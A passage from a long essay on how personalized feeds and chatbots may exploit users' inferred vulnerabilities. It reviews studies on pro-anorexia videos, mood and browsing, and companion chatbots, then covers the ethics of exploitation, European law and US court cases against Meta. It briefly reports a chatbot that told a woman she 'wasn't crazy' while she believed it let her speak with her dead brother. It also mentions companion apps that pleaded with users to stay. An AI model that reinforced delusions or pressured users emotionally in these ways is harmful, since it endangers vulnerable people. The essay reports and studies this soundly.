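| Different people answer one survey | Whether exposure and symptoms go together | No way to know which came first |
| Clinicians describe one patient | That a sequence of events occurred | No comparison at all |

The order of the middle rows is debatable because the studies have different limits. An experiment can establish a cause, but ten minutes is hardly long enough to measure an illness. Researchers can follow an illness for a year with surveys, but they can't establish its cause that way.

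Some studies change whether people use an app at all, some change which posts they see, and a few change whether software selects posts for each user. Only the last kind tests personalization itself. Someone who deletes Facebook, for example, may feel better because they are sleeping more.

### Seven minutes of pro-anorexia videos

Blackburn and Hogg (2024), in *#ForYou?*, showed 273 women aged 18 to 28 a compilation of TikTok clips lasting seven to eight minutes. They randomly assigned 126 women to pro-anorexia clips about starving, suppressing hunger and losing weight fast, and 147 to clips of nature, cooking, animals and comedy. Body satisfaction, measured on a nine-point scale, fell by 0.44 points among the women who saw the pro-anorexia clips and by 0.17 among the others. The difference of 0.27 points is about 0.16 standard deviations (SD), a measure of how large an effect is relative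 to the ordinary differences between people. The pro-anorexia clips also slightly increased women's acceptance of society's ideals of appearance.

Of the 838 people who agreed to take part, 555 did not finish. Most of them left before the video, during questionnaires about their bodies and eating, so the women who found the subject most upsetting may be missing from the results. The researchers also excluded one volunteer because she had once had an eating disorder. The experiment therefore measures the reactions of fairly robust women. For evidence on patients, Blackburn and Hogg cite a study by Green in which people with diagnosed eating disorders reported worse symptoms after ten minutes of pro-anorexia posts on Tumblr.

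Milder content has less consistent effects. In an experiment by Pryde and Prichard, TikTok fitness videos worsened young women's mood and increased how much they compared their appearance with other people's, but did not make them less satisfied with their bodies. Participants in such studies can't swipe away from the videos. *Algorithms and Parasitic Content on Social Media* is a registered plan for an experiment that would let participants skip through a ten-minute stream, to test whether they manage to avoid weight-loss or body-positive videos they have said they would rather not see.

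Blackburn and Hogg did not contact the women again, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted, which matters more than its initial size. A 0.27-point drop that disappears overnight would have no lasting effect, even after a hundred evenings of such videos, but if a tenth of each drop remained, those evenings would lower satisfaction by 2.7 points on a nine-point scale.

### Low mood and negative web pages

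Kelly and Sharot (2024), in *Web-browsing patterns reflect and shape mood and mental health*, tested whether people in a worse mood seek out more negative material and whether that material worsens their mood. They first collected browsing histories from 287 people over five days and another 447 on one day, and scored the text of each page for negative words. People who read more negative pages had slightly worse symptoms of anxiety, depression, social withdrawal and compulsion, with correlations of 0.13 and 0.14. People who started a session in a worse mood chose more negative pages, and those who read more negative pages ended in a worse mood than their starting mood predicted.

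An experiment with 102 people then tested cause and effect. Participants read either two very negative or two neutral web pages and rated their mood. The negative pages lowered mood (standardized coefficient −0.50), although the average mood scores printed in the paper seem to have their signs reversed. Everyone then browsed freely for ten minutes, and those who had read the negative pages chose more negative ones (a difference of 0.44 SD).

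The experiment is good evidence that negative pages lower mood for some minutes. It is weaker evidence that low mood leads people to negative pages, because the researchers changed what people read but did not change their mood separately. Someone who has just read about a murder may look up the murderer out of curiosity rather than because of low mood.

Even if both effects are real, the loop does not have to run out of control. Suppose that each drop in mood leads to browsing that lowers mood again, by a fraction g of the drop before it. If g is below 1, the total fall is

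1 + g + g² + … = 1 / (1 − g)

times the original drop. In the studies of ordinary browsing, a mood one SD lower went with pages 0.08 to 0.10 SD more negative, and pages one SD more negative went with a mood 0.04 to 0.09 SD lower afterwards. Multiplying the two gives a g below 0.01, so the loop would deepen a bad mood by less than 1%.

These figures are correlations based on a crude count of negative words, and the real links may be stronger. The participants also chose their own pages. A feed that showed people sadder clips when their mood was low would raise g, and at g = 0.5 the total fall in mood would be twice the original drop. Kelly and Sharot did not test a recommendation algorithm, but they suggest that such algorithms might strengthen the loop.

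The researchers also tested a way to weaken this pattern by adding labels to search results showing whether a page tends to make readers feel better or worse. People chose fewer negative pages when they saw the labels. In a follow-up with 200 other people, those who picked more positive pages felt better afterwards. But everyone in the follow-up saw the labels, so it cannot show that labels improve mood.

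### Following the same people for months

Eating disorders develop over months, so a study of a single browsing session cannot capture that process. Maes and Vandenbosch surveyed 229 Belgian adolescent girls three times over about nine months, according to a review of TikTok research by Griffiths and colleagues. They tested whether girls who had used TikTok more than usual later felt worse about their bodies than usual. Comparing each girl with herself removes the influence of stable differences between girls, such as temperament and family. The study found no significant effect in either direction.

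The null result is weak evidence of safety. Griffiths and colleagues call the study highly underpowered, meaning it had too few participants to detect changes of a plausible size. It also measured how much the girls said they used TikTok, not what they saw. Time on the app did not distinguish patients from healthy controls in the Melbourne comparison, and Blackburn and Hogg found no significant difference in disordered eating between light and heavy TikTok users.

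Strickland and colleagues' nine-week study of students has a different problem: its analysis mixed differences between students with changes within each student. Suppose Hannah has severe symptoms of disordered eating and watches many dieting videos throughout the study, while Chloe has no symptoms and watches none. Data from women like them would show a strong association even though nobody had changed. Even taken at face value, the results suggest that disordered eating leads people to dieting videos, and they leave open whether the videos make the eating worse.

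### Experiments on working feeds

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested alternative ways of ranking posts on Facebook, X and Reddit during and after the 2024 American election campaign. Their 9,386 participants installed a browser extension that kept the platforms' own ranking for a control group and applied one of five alternatives for everyone else, for example by moving up compassionate posts or adding news from reliable outlets. After up to six months, hostility between supporters of the two parties had fallen very slightly, and there was no effect on wellbeing.

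The researchers chose the rankings to reduce political division or inform people, and none targeted content about illness, dieting or self-harm. The extension also did not work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. The result is good evidence that making a feed more civil does little for the average user's wellbeing, but it is hardly relevant to a woman whose phone shows her dieting videos every night.

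In a smaller experiment, *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) followed 664 users of the same three platforms for six weeks. For some of them, an extension hid posts and comments that a classifier labeled toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to make people leave a discussion. Surprisingly, these users' symptoms of anxiety and depression worsened by 0.15 SD relative to the control groups, or 0.7 points on a 21-point clinical scale for anxiety and about 1 point on a 27-point scale for depression. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points, and symptoms were still higher six weeks after the main survey.

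Hiding the same proportion of posts at random had no such effect, so seeing fewer posts does not explain it. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think the filter cut people off from those they knew. A cousin's angry post about politics is unpleasant, but it also keeps people in touch with the cousin. Loneliness rose by 0.34 SD, and the harm was greater for people who saw more posts from peers and fewer from celebrities and organizations.

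The experiment undermines an inference that much of the debate relies on, that people must be better off without unpleasant posts. It does not show that pro-anorexia videos are good for anyone, because a gentle, friendly video about living on 600 calories a day is not toxic by the study's definition. The result needs replication, because the effect is large for such a small change.

Experiments in which people give up an app altogether have had modest results. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite two by Allcott and colleagues, in which people who temporarily left Facebook before American elections improved by 0.09 SD on a measure of wellbeing and by about 0.06 SD on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety. *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) reports a field experiment on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Participants who were paid to stop using the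 app for four weeks reported worse mental health. Others, who kept the app but turned off personalization, used it less afterwards and felt more efficient at work or study.

Experiments that turn personalization off come closest to testing whether personalized exposure makes people worse. *For you vs. for everyone* (2025) compared the same 88 TikTok users during one week with personalization and one week without it, but it studied engagement, not illness, and the personalized week always came first. *Lessons Learned from a Field Experiment on TikTok's Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) describes a larger experiment that was still in progress in June 2025. Some of its 700 participants turned off personalization for two weeks, and the researchers measured everyone's mental health before and after. Two weeks is short for a change in symptoms, and the average participant probably has no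 disorder, but the design tests the effect of personalized selection while letting participants keep the app.

### Four weeks with a friendlier chatbot

Chatbots are easier to study this way because researchers can run their own. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activations to make it cool and formal for some people and "relationship-seeking" for others, with jokes, simulated feelings and signs of personal interest. They also randomly varied whether it remembered earlier conversations and whether people discussed personal matters or politics.

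The relationship-seeking chatbot had no detectable effect on emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and wellbeing (0.00 SD, with a margin of error of 0.05). Memory made no difference either. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 SD. In a comparison that was not randomized, however, they were no worse off than a separate group who had used the chatbot only once, so talking about their feelings may have been more unhelpful than harmful.

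People's attachment to the chatbot did change. At first, participants rated the relationship-seeking version 11 points more engaging than the formal one on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4. Yet users of the relationship-seeking version felt sadder than users of the formal one when conversations ended, and became more interested in having an AI companion in future. This resembles a pattern described in addiction research, where people can want something more without liking it more, though sadness at a goodbye is much milder than a craving.

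Kirk and colleagues report that 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The researchers sorted people into four groups by whether wanting and liking rose or fell, and chance alone would put about a quarter of people in each group. The comparison between randomized groups is more informative. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who got a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a formal one, or for every 11 when the conversations were also personal.

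Google DeepMind's *Tailored to you* tested personalization more directly, with 992 people who asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. For some people the chatbot had memories of earlier sessions, for some it had a profile based on a questionnaire, and for some it had neither. Personalization did not make people feel closer to the chatbot or accept more of its impossible suggestions. People whose chatbot had memories disclosed more and more about themselves. The trial did not measure symptoms, and five days would have been too short to change them much.

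These trials are good evidence that a warm chatbot with a memory does not harm ordinary people within a month. But the participants had short conversations in a study with safeguards and monitoring, so the trials cannot establish what happens to someone who talks to a companion chatbot for four hours every night.

### Delusions and suicidal crises

Evidence about the worst outcomes comes mainly from individual cases. In 2025, psychiatrists in San Francisco described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot, which told her that she wasn't crazy. She recovered in hospital with medication, then relapsed three months later. The chat logs are unusually direct evidence that a chatbot encouraged a delusion, but she had also been short of sleep and was taking stimulants for ADHD, and either can contribute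 to psychosis. Kirk and colleagues mention lawsuits over the deaths of young chatbot users. A verdict in such a case would decide who was liable for one death but wouldn't show how often such deaths occur.

Cases like these would occur even if chatbots had no effect. Population studies find that roughly 25 in every 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder for the first time each year. At that rate, a chatbot with 800 million users would have about 200,000 new cases among them each year, and some of those people would have talked to it about their delusions. A chatbot could still worsen some of these cases or cause others, but counting reports cannot show how many.

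In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With the 800 million weekly users the company reported at the time, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. These estimates are a strong reason to make the chatbot's replies safe. They measure how many people in crisis use the chatbot, but not how many crises it caused. Such low rates are also sensitive to error, since a detector that wrongly flagged 0.07% of healthy users could produce the whole psychosis estimate from false positives alone.

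To assess harm from crisis rates, researchers would have to compare the rate of new crises in heavy chatbot users with the rate in similar people who use chatbots little or not at all. Even this comparison would be hard to interpret, because people who are becoming ill may use chatbots more as they withdraw from friends.

### What people gain

Personalized videos about mental health can also help people, such as the woman whose TikTok feed led to her ADHD diagnosis. People who are ashamed of hurting themselves may find it easier to tell strangers than a parent. Murray and Fox surveyed 79 members of an online self-injury group. Just over 40% said that taking part had reduced their self-injury, while 11% said that taking part had led to self-injury.

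In *Examining the Relationship Between the Use of a Mobile Peer-Support App*, Kruzan, Whitlock and Bazarova (2021) linked the activity logs of 268 users of TalkLife, an app where young people support one another, to 697 survey answers about self-injury. Each unit increase in a user's recent viewing of triggering posts was associated with about 20% lower odds of self-injury. More active users also had fewer thoughts of self-injury.

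Other results were less reassuring. People who viewed more triggering posts felt better able to resist self-injury but also had stronger intentions to do it, and those who published triggering posts were more likely to have injured themselves. Kruzan and colleagues suggest that some people with a strong urge look at severe cases to put themselves off self-injury. That would explain the combination, but it is unclear from the logs whether the viewing or the urge came first. The researchers also started with 31 variables and dropped those that predicted little, which tends to leave some findings that are due to chance.

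The TalkLife study counted a view when a user dismissed a warning to open a post, so these users had chosen to look. The same post might affect someone differently if it appeared without warning in an engagement-ranked feed.

The evidence that recovery videos on TikTok help is weaker. Griffiths and colleagues examined the feeds of 42 patients and found that those who received more recovery videos had neither milder nor more severe symptoms. The sample was too small to detect anything but a fairly large difference. Many recovery videos also contain both helpful and harmful material, so their effects could have cancelled out.

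### When an average hides a minority

Most of the average effects in these experiments are close to zero, which is compatible with serious harm to a few people. Suppose that a feed worsens the symptoms of a vulnerable 5% of users by 0.5 SD, about as much as a useful course of treatment would improve them, and has no effect on anyone else. The average effect is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 SD. The chatbot trial by Kirk and colleagues, with more than 2,000 participants, could not have distinguished an effect that small from zero. If the other 95% also improved by about 0.026 SD, the average would be zero, and it would not reveal the harm however many ordinary users were sampled.

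An average effect near zero could hide harm to a minority, but it isn't evidence of that harm, because the same result would appear if 5% of people improved by 0.5 SD or if nobody changed. To establish that a minority is harmed, researchers have to identify that minority in advance and show that its members do worse with the exposure than without it.

Searching for the minority afterwards is unreliable, because a researcher who divides participants in 20 ways, by age, sex, favourite app and so on, should expect about one comparison to look significant by chance. *Researchers Embrace Complexity in Social Media and Teen Mental Health*, a Tech Policy Press article, describes a study that avoids fixed groups and estimates a separate effect of each platform for each teenager. The results looked worse for TikTok and YouTube than for apps that teenagers use mainly to talk to friends. The study is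 descriptive, however, so a teenager who turns to TikTok on bad days would look much like one whom TikTok makes feel worse.

Personalized exposure probably makes some people with eating disorders worse, though this is unproven. TikTok shows them far more dieting and pro-anorexia videos than it shows others, and a few minutes of such videos make even healthy women less satisfied with their bodies. It would be surprising if patients were unaffected. But nobody has shown that months of a personalized feed leave patients more ill than they would otherwise have been. Harm is also plausible for people with depression, health anxiety or compulsive gambling, but the evidence is weaker.

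The missing experiment could be fairly small if it studied vulnerable users. Researchers would need about 63 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.5 SD, compared with about 25,000 in each to detect an average effect of 0.025 SD among ordinary users. They could recruit patients who already use TikTok, turn off personalization for half of them, and measure everyone's symptoms for several months. Nobody would have to watch anything more harmful than what their own feed already showed them.

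## When using an inferred vulnerability is exploitation, in ethics and in law

A casino that sends a man a free bet because he has just lost heavily is trying to profit from his distress. This can wrong him even if he deletes the message and does not become ill. The moral judgement in the fourth premise therefore does not depend entirely on the missing experiment about harm.

Using a person's weakness to influence them is considered exploitation when it serves your own ends, goes against their interests and bypasses their judgement. A baker who sells bread to a hungry customer profits from the customer's need but also satisfies it. A doctor who shows a worried smoker his X-ray relies on fear but gives him a good reason to quit. By contrast, the free bet benefits the casino, will probably cost the man money, and works best while he is too upset to think about the odds.

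Exploitation may not always require all of these conditions. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued that a deal can be exploitative even if both sides gain from it, as when someone charges a traveller dying of thirst an outrageous price for water. The widow who buys an overpriced memorial package might still prefer it to having none, and the main wrong in her case is the price. In most disputes about personalization, the harder question is whether the system bypassed someone's judgement, which theories of manipulation address.

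### Hidden influence and careless influence

In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. It changes a person's decision without the person understanding how, usually by exploiting a weakness in the way they decide. Persuasion, by contrast, gives people reasons they can weigh, and coercion leaves them no acceptable alternative. Personal data make manipulation easier by helping a company find each person's weaknesses and change what that person sees without anyone else noticing.

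In *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2022), Michael Klenk argues that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. A guilt trip can be obvious and still work. He says manipulators choose a method because it is effective and don't care whether it helps the other person see good reasons for acting. The companion apps that pleaded with users to stay support his view, because the pleas worked even though users could read them.

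Four cases show where the two theories agree and where they differ.

| Case | Is the influence hidden? | Is it careless about reasons? | Is it against the person's interest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide-prevention prompt | The inference is, but the message isn't | Not if staff chose it to inform people | Rarely |
| Casino offer after a loss | The reason for its timing usually is | Yes | Usually |
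| Sad playlist for a sad listener | Partly | Often | It depends on the listener |
| Feed whose designers intended no harm | Yes | Yes | For some users |

The suicide-prevention prompt uses an inferred vulnerability but gives the person a phone number and an obvious reason to call it. It isn't exploitation, although it may be intrusive, and people who never wanted a platform to assess their mental health can reasonably object. Under Klenk's theory, oddly, the prompt would count as manipulative if the platform's staff tested twenty wordings and kept the one that produced the most calls, without considering people's reasons to call.

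The casino offer is a problem for the idea of hidden influence. If the message read, "We are sending you this because you lost £200 tonight and people who have just lost tend to bet again," nothing would be hidden, but the offer would still exploit him if he was too distressed to resist. Klenk's account explains this better than the idea of hidden influence does.

Sad listeners often want sad music, and many find it comforting, so a streaming service that recommends it is not working against them. That changes if the service learns that a listener feels worse after every session but keeps recommending the same songs because she listens for longer.

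Klenk's theory also fits the fourth case better. Perhaps nobody at the company planned to exploit anyone, but its staff chose a ranking because it increased watch time, without asking whether users had good reasons to keep watching. However, his theory also covers much harmless behaviour, such as playing cheerful music in a shop, so carelessness about reasons is not enough to make an influence wrong. It becomes exploitation when the influence also uses a weakness against the person's interest.

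### Whether exploitation requires intent

A company can exploit users through a feed that nobody designed to do harm. Although the ranking model has no goals of its own, the company uses it to sell advertising and earns more when a distressed user keeps watching. The company can therefore profit from weaknesses that none of its employees has ever thought about.

A company's blame depends partly on what it knows. A landlord who fails to have a boiler checked is negligent. If he learns from a report that it leaks carbon monoxide and leaves it running, he is doing something much worse, even though he doesn't want anyone to die. Meta's internal study of body-focused content did not show that Instagram's feed made teenagers unhappy, but after reading it the company could no longer treat the possibility as remote.

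Knowing that customers are vulnerable may not be enough to make selling to them exploitation. A brewery knows that heavy drinkers buy a large share of its beer, and few people would call every sale to them exploitation. A feed that adapts to watch time is importantly different because it automatically offers more to the people who find it hardest to stop. The company can also change the ranking without closing the business.

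### Consent and the case of RTM

Users usually agree to profiling when they accept an app's terms, but that doesn't mean they agree to every use of the profile. A man who lets a friend read his diary has not agreed to let the friend use it to talk him out of his savings. Consent can make it acceptable to act on a vulnerability if it is specific enough. People who buy tickets to a horror film have agreed to be frightened, and a listener who asks for sad songs has little reason to complain about getting them.

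Gambling is a harder case because the vulnerability can affect consent. During a losing streak, a man might tick a box to receive free-bet offers and regret it the next morning. British gamblers can also sign up in a calm moment to a national scheme that blocks them from licensed gambling sites.

British courts have considered this problem in the case of a recovering gambling addict, known as RTM, who sought damages from Sky Betting and Gaming for harm, distress and financial loss, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Gambling with Consent* (2025). *Court of Appeal clears the water for gambling marketers*, published by the gambling lawyers' association IMGL, reports that in 2017 and 2018 the company placed cookies on his devices, processed his personal data and sent him targeted marketing.

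In January 2025 the High Court ruled that his consent was invalid. The judge accepted that he had the mental capacity to consent and that he wanted the marketing, "even perhaps craved it" (quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). But she placed him in a small group of people whose gambling had damaged their ability to make such decisions freely. Her reasoning resembles the distinction between wanting and liking, because a craving for betting offers is poor evidence that someone, on reflection, agrees to receive them.

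The Court of Appeal's *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026) overturned the High Court's ruling on 21 April. It held that the test for consent is objective, so a court should not examine the person's private state of mind. SCL's *Court of Appeal clarifies consent standard in gambling advertising case* explains that vulnerability short of a lack of mental capacity does not affect consent. A company's knowledge that a customer is a problem gambler also has no bearing on whether he consented. The appeal judges also found the High Court's approach procedurally unfair, partly because RTM had not argued his case in those terms.

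According to the law firm Bird & Bird, the judges reasoned that companies cannot be expected to know a customer's state of mind. That is right for most businesses, but less convincing for a company whose software estimates which customers are likely to bet again after a loss. Still, the judges had reason to worry about certainty. A moderately accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the people it flags, and a business could not run if the validity of every ticked box depended on such guesses.

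The Court of Appeal sent RTM's case back to the High Court, where he can still argue that the company processed his data unfairly. Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm, thinks the judges' side remarks may have opened the way to this different argument. Fairness is probably the better question because it concerns how a company used what it knew. The Gambling Commission, which licenses British operators, separately requires them to stop marketing to customers who show strong signs of harm. Operators therefore have to infer vulnerability to protect people, and could use the same inference to exploit them.

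### What European law covers

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits companies from processing data about health unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Health includes mental health, and the EU's Court of Justice reads the rule broadly. In 2022 it held that data count as sensitive even if they reveal something sensitive only indirectly, such as the name of an official's partner, which can reveal the official's sexual orientation. In 2024 it held that data from online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data, even though the customer might be buying for someone else.

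Taken literally, these rulings could make almost any long viewing history count as health data. But an order for medicine is much stronger evidence of illness than a run of late nights on TikTok, and the judgments set no numerical threshold for how probable an inference must be. A company that labels someone "probably depressed" is clearly at risk of breaking the rule. It is less clear how the rule applies to a latent representation that nobody has examined, and this unfortunately gives companies a reason not to examine what their systems have inferred.

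Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies only if the system has the objective or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Because an effect is enough, a regulator doesn't have to prove intent. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

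It is uncertain whether depression counts as a disability under the Act. The Act takes its definition from another EU law, which covers long-term mental impairments that may hinder a person's full participation in society. Severe, recurring depression probably fits, but three weeks of low mood after a break-up probably doesn't. A long-standing gambling disorder could also fit. A gambler's debts might count as an economic situation, though a casino could argue that it exploited his compulsion rather than the debts that resulted from it.

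The mourner and the insomniac would have more trouble, because under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, experiences anyone can have, such as loneliness, do not by themselves amount to a specific social situation. A separate ban on manipulative and deceptive techniques might help them, since it doesn't depend on membership of a group. Under either ban, someone would still have to show that significant harm occurred or was reasonably likely. That is hard to show for a feed with the existing studies, but easier for a gambling offer, because bank statements record the losses.

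The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers platforms more specifically. It bans adverts based on profiling if the profiling uses sensitive data, such as health data, or if the platform knows with reasonable certainty that the user is a minor. These bans don't apply to the ordinary ranking of posts, so under these rules a platform could still let a woman's eating disorder influence which videos it shows her.

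The DSA fills part of this gap for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess and reduce systemic risks, including serious negative consequences for people's mental wellbeing, and must offer at least one version of their feed that does not use profiling. In February 2026 the European Commission issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke the DSA. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalized recommendations, and considered that TikTok had not properly assessed their effects on users. TikTok rejected the finding, which is not a final decision.

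### The American verdicts

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury decided the first of thousands of lawsuits accusing social media companies of addicting young people. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman named Kaley, said she became addicted as a child and that the addiction worsened her mental health. The jury found that Meta and Google's YouTube were negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in harming her, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. California allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud, so the jury thought the companies had done something worse than be careless.

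Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so Kaley's lawyers focused on features of the apps, such as infinite scroll and autoplay. The verdict does not establish that anyone inferred her vulnerabilities or targeted her because of them. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and Google said YouTube would also appeal.

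The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay the state $375 million. The jurors decided that Meta had knowingly damaged children's mental health and hidden what it knew about their sexual exploitation on its apps (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*). In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, comparing its platforms to factories and the harm to children to pollution. He treated Meta as a public nuisance, the legal category for harms to a whole community, and the money will help pay for state programmes (Moon, 2026, *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million in New Mexico*).

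Biedscheid also ordered changes to Facebook and Instagram that would last five years (Sinkewicz, 2026, *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections*). Users under 18 in New Mexico would get no more than 90 hours a month, and the apps would hide the number of likes on their accounts unless a parent chose otherwise. The order also restricts AI chatbots and requires warnings. But it sets no deadline for the measures, and Meta said it would appeal. Biedscheid left infinite scroll, autoplay and algorithmic recommendations unrestricted because Meta's competitors use them too, and restricting only Meta would put it at a disadvantage.

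Later that month, Meta settled with nearly all the other states, eight days after a trial began in Oakland, California. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main terms, which needed court approval. Users under 18 would have a two-hour daily limit and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. unless a parent lifted these restrictions. They would not see like counts and could choose a feed without personalization. An independent auditor would check that Meta complied.

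Reports of the cost of Meta's settlement with the states range from $17 billion to $18 billion. The American Enterprise Institute's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) mentions a separate agreement with Texas, which the higher figure apparently includes. Roughly 30% of the money depends on TikTok and YouTube accepting matching restrictions and payments, according to the privacy group EPIC. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) argues that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. Meta denied the states' allegations and admitted no wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026).

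The time limits would miss many compulsive users. In the study of donated TikTok histories, the users most likely to be addicted watched an average of 87 minutes a day, well below both New Mexico's limit of about three hours and the settlement's two hours. They watched more at night, so blocking the apps overnight may help more. The unpersonalized feed deals most directly with vulnerability targeting, but a teenager has to choose it. None of these measures would protect the 40-year-old mourner, because they all depend on age.

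A second Los Angeles trial could have produced a verdict on eating disorders, but the cases settled before a jury could decide whether the apps had harmed the plaintiffs. K.D.B., an 18-year-old from Mississippi, blamed the apps' design for her disordered eating and other mental health problems. Meta settled with another plaintiff, S.J., days before the trial and with K.D.B. on 30 October, during jury selection, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). Snap, which owns Snapchat, settled with both a few days later, as Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports.

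Another New Mexico case that October concerned privacy, not mental health. A judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, or about $580 per violation, after a jury found more than 43 million violations of consumer law (Schuettler, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*). The judge wrote that Facebook had falsely promised users control over their data. If the ruling survives Meta's appeal, it will weaken any defence based on consent, because people misled about how a company uses their data have not given informed consent.

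### Disputed science

Meta responded to the Los Angeles verdict by saying that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". Critics of the verdicts have good evidence for caution, since average effects in experiments are small, no long trial has tested a personalized feed on vulnerable users, and Kaley might have become ill anyway. Sonia Livingstone, a professor at the London School of Economics, told Huamani and Schuettler that it is unclear which features harm children most. She said there is ample evidence that vulnerable children are more susceptible to them, and added that features may do more harm together than studies of each one suggest.

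Meta's statement doesn't quite address the legal claim. In California, negligence can be a substantial factor in someone's illness without being the only cause, though it generally isn't a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. A civil jury also only has to decide whether the claim is more likely true than not.

Even that standard is hard to meet if the evidence comes from groups. Suppose 10 in every 100 girls in some group would develop an eating disorder anyway, and a personalized feed raises the number to 15. For any one of the 15, the chance that she would have stayed well without the feed is 5 in 15, or 33%. She would lose if the jury had no other evidence. The feed would have to double the number, to 20, before the chance reached 50%. Private messages, medical records and viewing history might raise or lower the probability in her case, and Kaley's jury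 heard five weeks of evidence.

A state can more easily rely on such figures. If the same increase occurred among 100,000 girls, the feed would make 5,000 of them ill, and the state would not have to identify which ones. But it would still need evidence that the increase was real. According to EPIC, the states relied heavily on Meta's internal research and messages to show that the company understood the risks. These documents are strong evidence about what Meta knew and whether it misled the public. As evidence that Instagram makes teenagers ill, they are only as good as the studies behind them, and the best-known of these found a correlation.

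### The threat to speech

Critics of the verdicts on mental health argue that choosing which posts to show is a form of expression, so a jury that punishes a platform for its feed is punishing it for what it published. Meta made a similar objection to the $25 billion privacy case, calling it an attempt to "impose a tax on speech", though that case also concerned what the company had told users about hate speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court agreed that platforms are engaged in expression when they select and arrange posts according to their own standards. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), it struck down a Californian ban on selling violent video games to children, partly because the studies behind the ban showed correlation, not causation.

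Plaintiffs reply that infinite scroll and autoplay are parts of a product, not messages. American courts have sometimes accepted this kind of argument. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed parents to sue Snap over a filter that displayed a user's speed, after their sons died in a high-speed car crash. Critics answer that features do not do the harm alone, since hardly anyone would stay awake for an endless feed that bored them. The content does matter, but that doesn't make every feature expressive. A state can regulate a casino's free drinks even though the drinks would attract few people without the games.

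The Supreme Court also did not decide in *Moody* whether the First Amendment protects a feed that responds only to how users behave, without applying any standards about content. A feed ranked purely by watch time would come close to this. Real platforms also remove, demote or promote some kinds of post, so their lawyers can argue that the feed reflects the company's choices. That argument supports a First Amendment defense but makes it harder for platforms to say that the feed merely gives users what they want.

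Critics also fear that platforms will remove anything risky to protect themselves, which could include the recovery videos that some patients value or the ADHD videos that led a woman to her diagnosis. The remedies so far avoid much of this danger because a limit on hours applies equally to videos about football and dieting. But the evidence of vulnerability targeting is strongest for dieting videos in the feeds of people with eating disorders, and reducing those requires a rule about their subject. American courts are much more suspicious of such rules when the government imposes them, whereas the First Amendment would support a platform that chose to show fewer dieting videos to a woman with anorexia.

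## How to audit a system for vulnerability targeting

To enforce rules about vulnerability, a regulator has to find out what a company's software does with information about users' vulnerabilities. Strümke and colleagues divide this task into four questions. Do the data contain information about a given vulnerability? Does the system treat vulnerable users differently? Has its model formed an internal representation of the vulnerability? Does the model give weight to features associated with it? Each question needs its own test, and answering yes to one does not answer the others.

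### Information in the data

A model cannot extract more information about a person from a record than the record contains. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. If V is a person's vulnerability, X is the record of their behaviour, and Y is anything a model calculates from X, then

I(V; Y) ≤ I(V; X)

Here *I* stands for mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose 100 of an app's 1,000 users are depressed, and the app records only whether someone has used it after midnight. If 40 of the depressed users and 180 of the others have done so, then 40 of the 220 night users, or 18%, are depressed. However sophisticated a model is, this record doesn't justify estimating any user's chance of depression at more than 18%.

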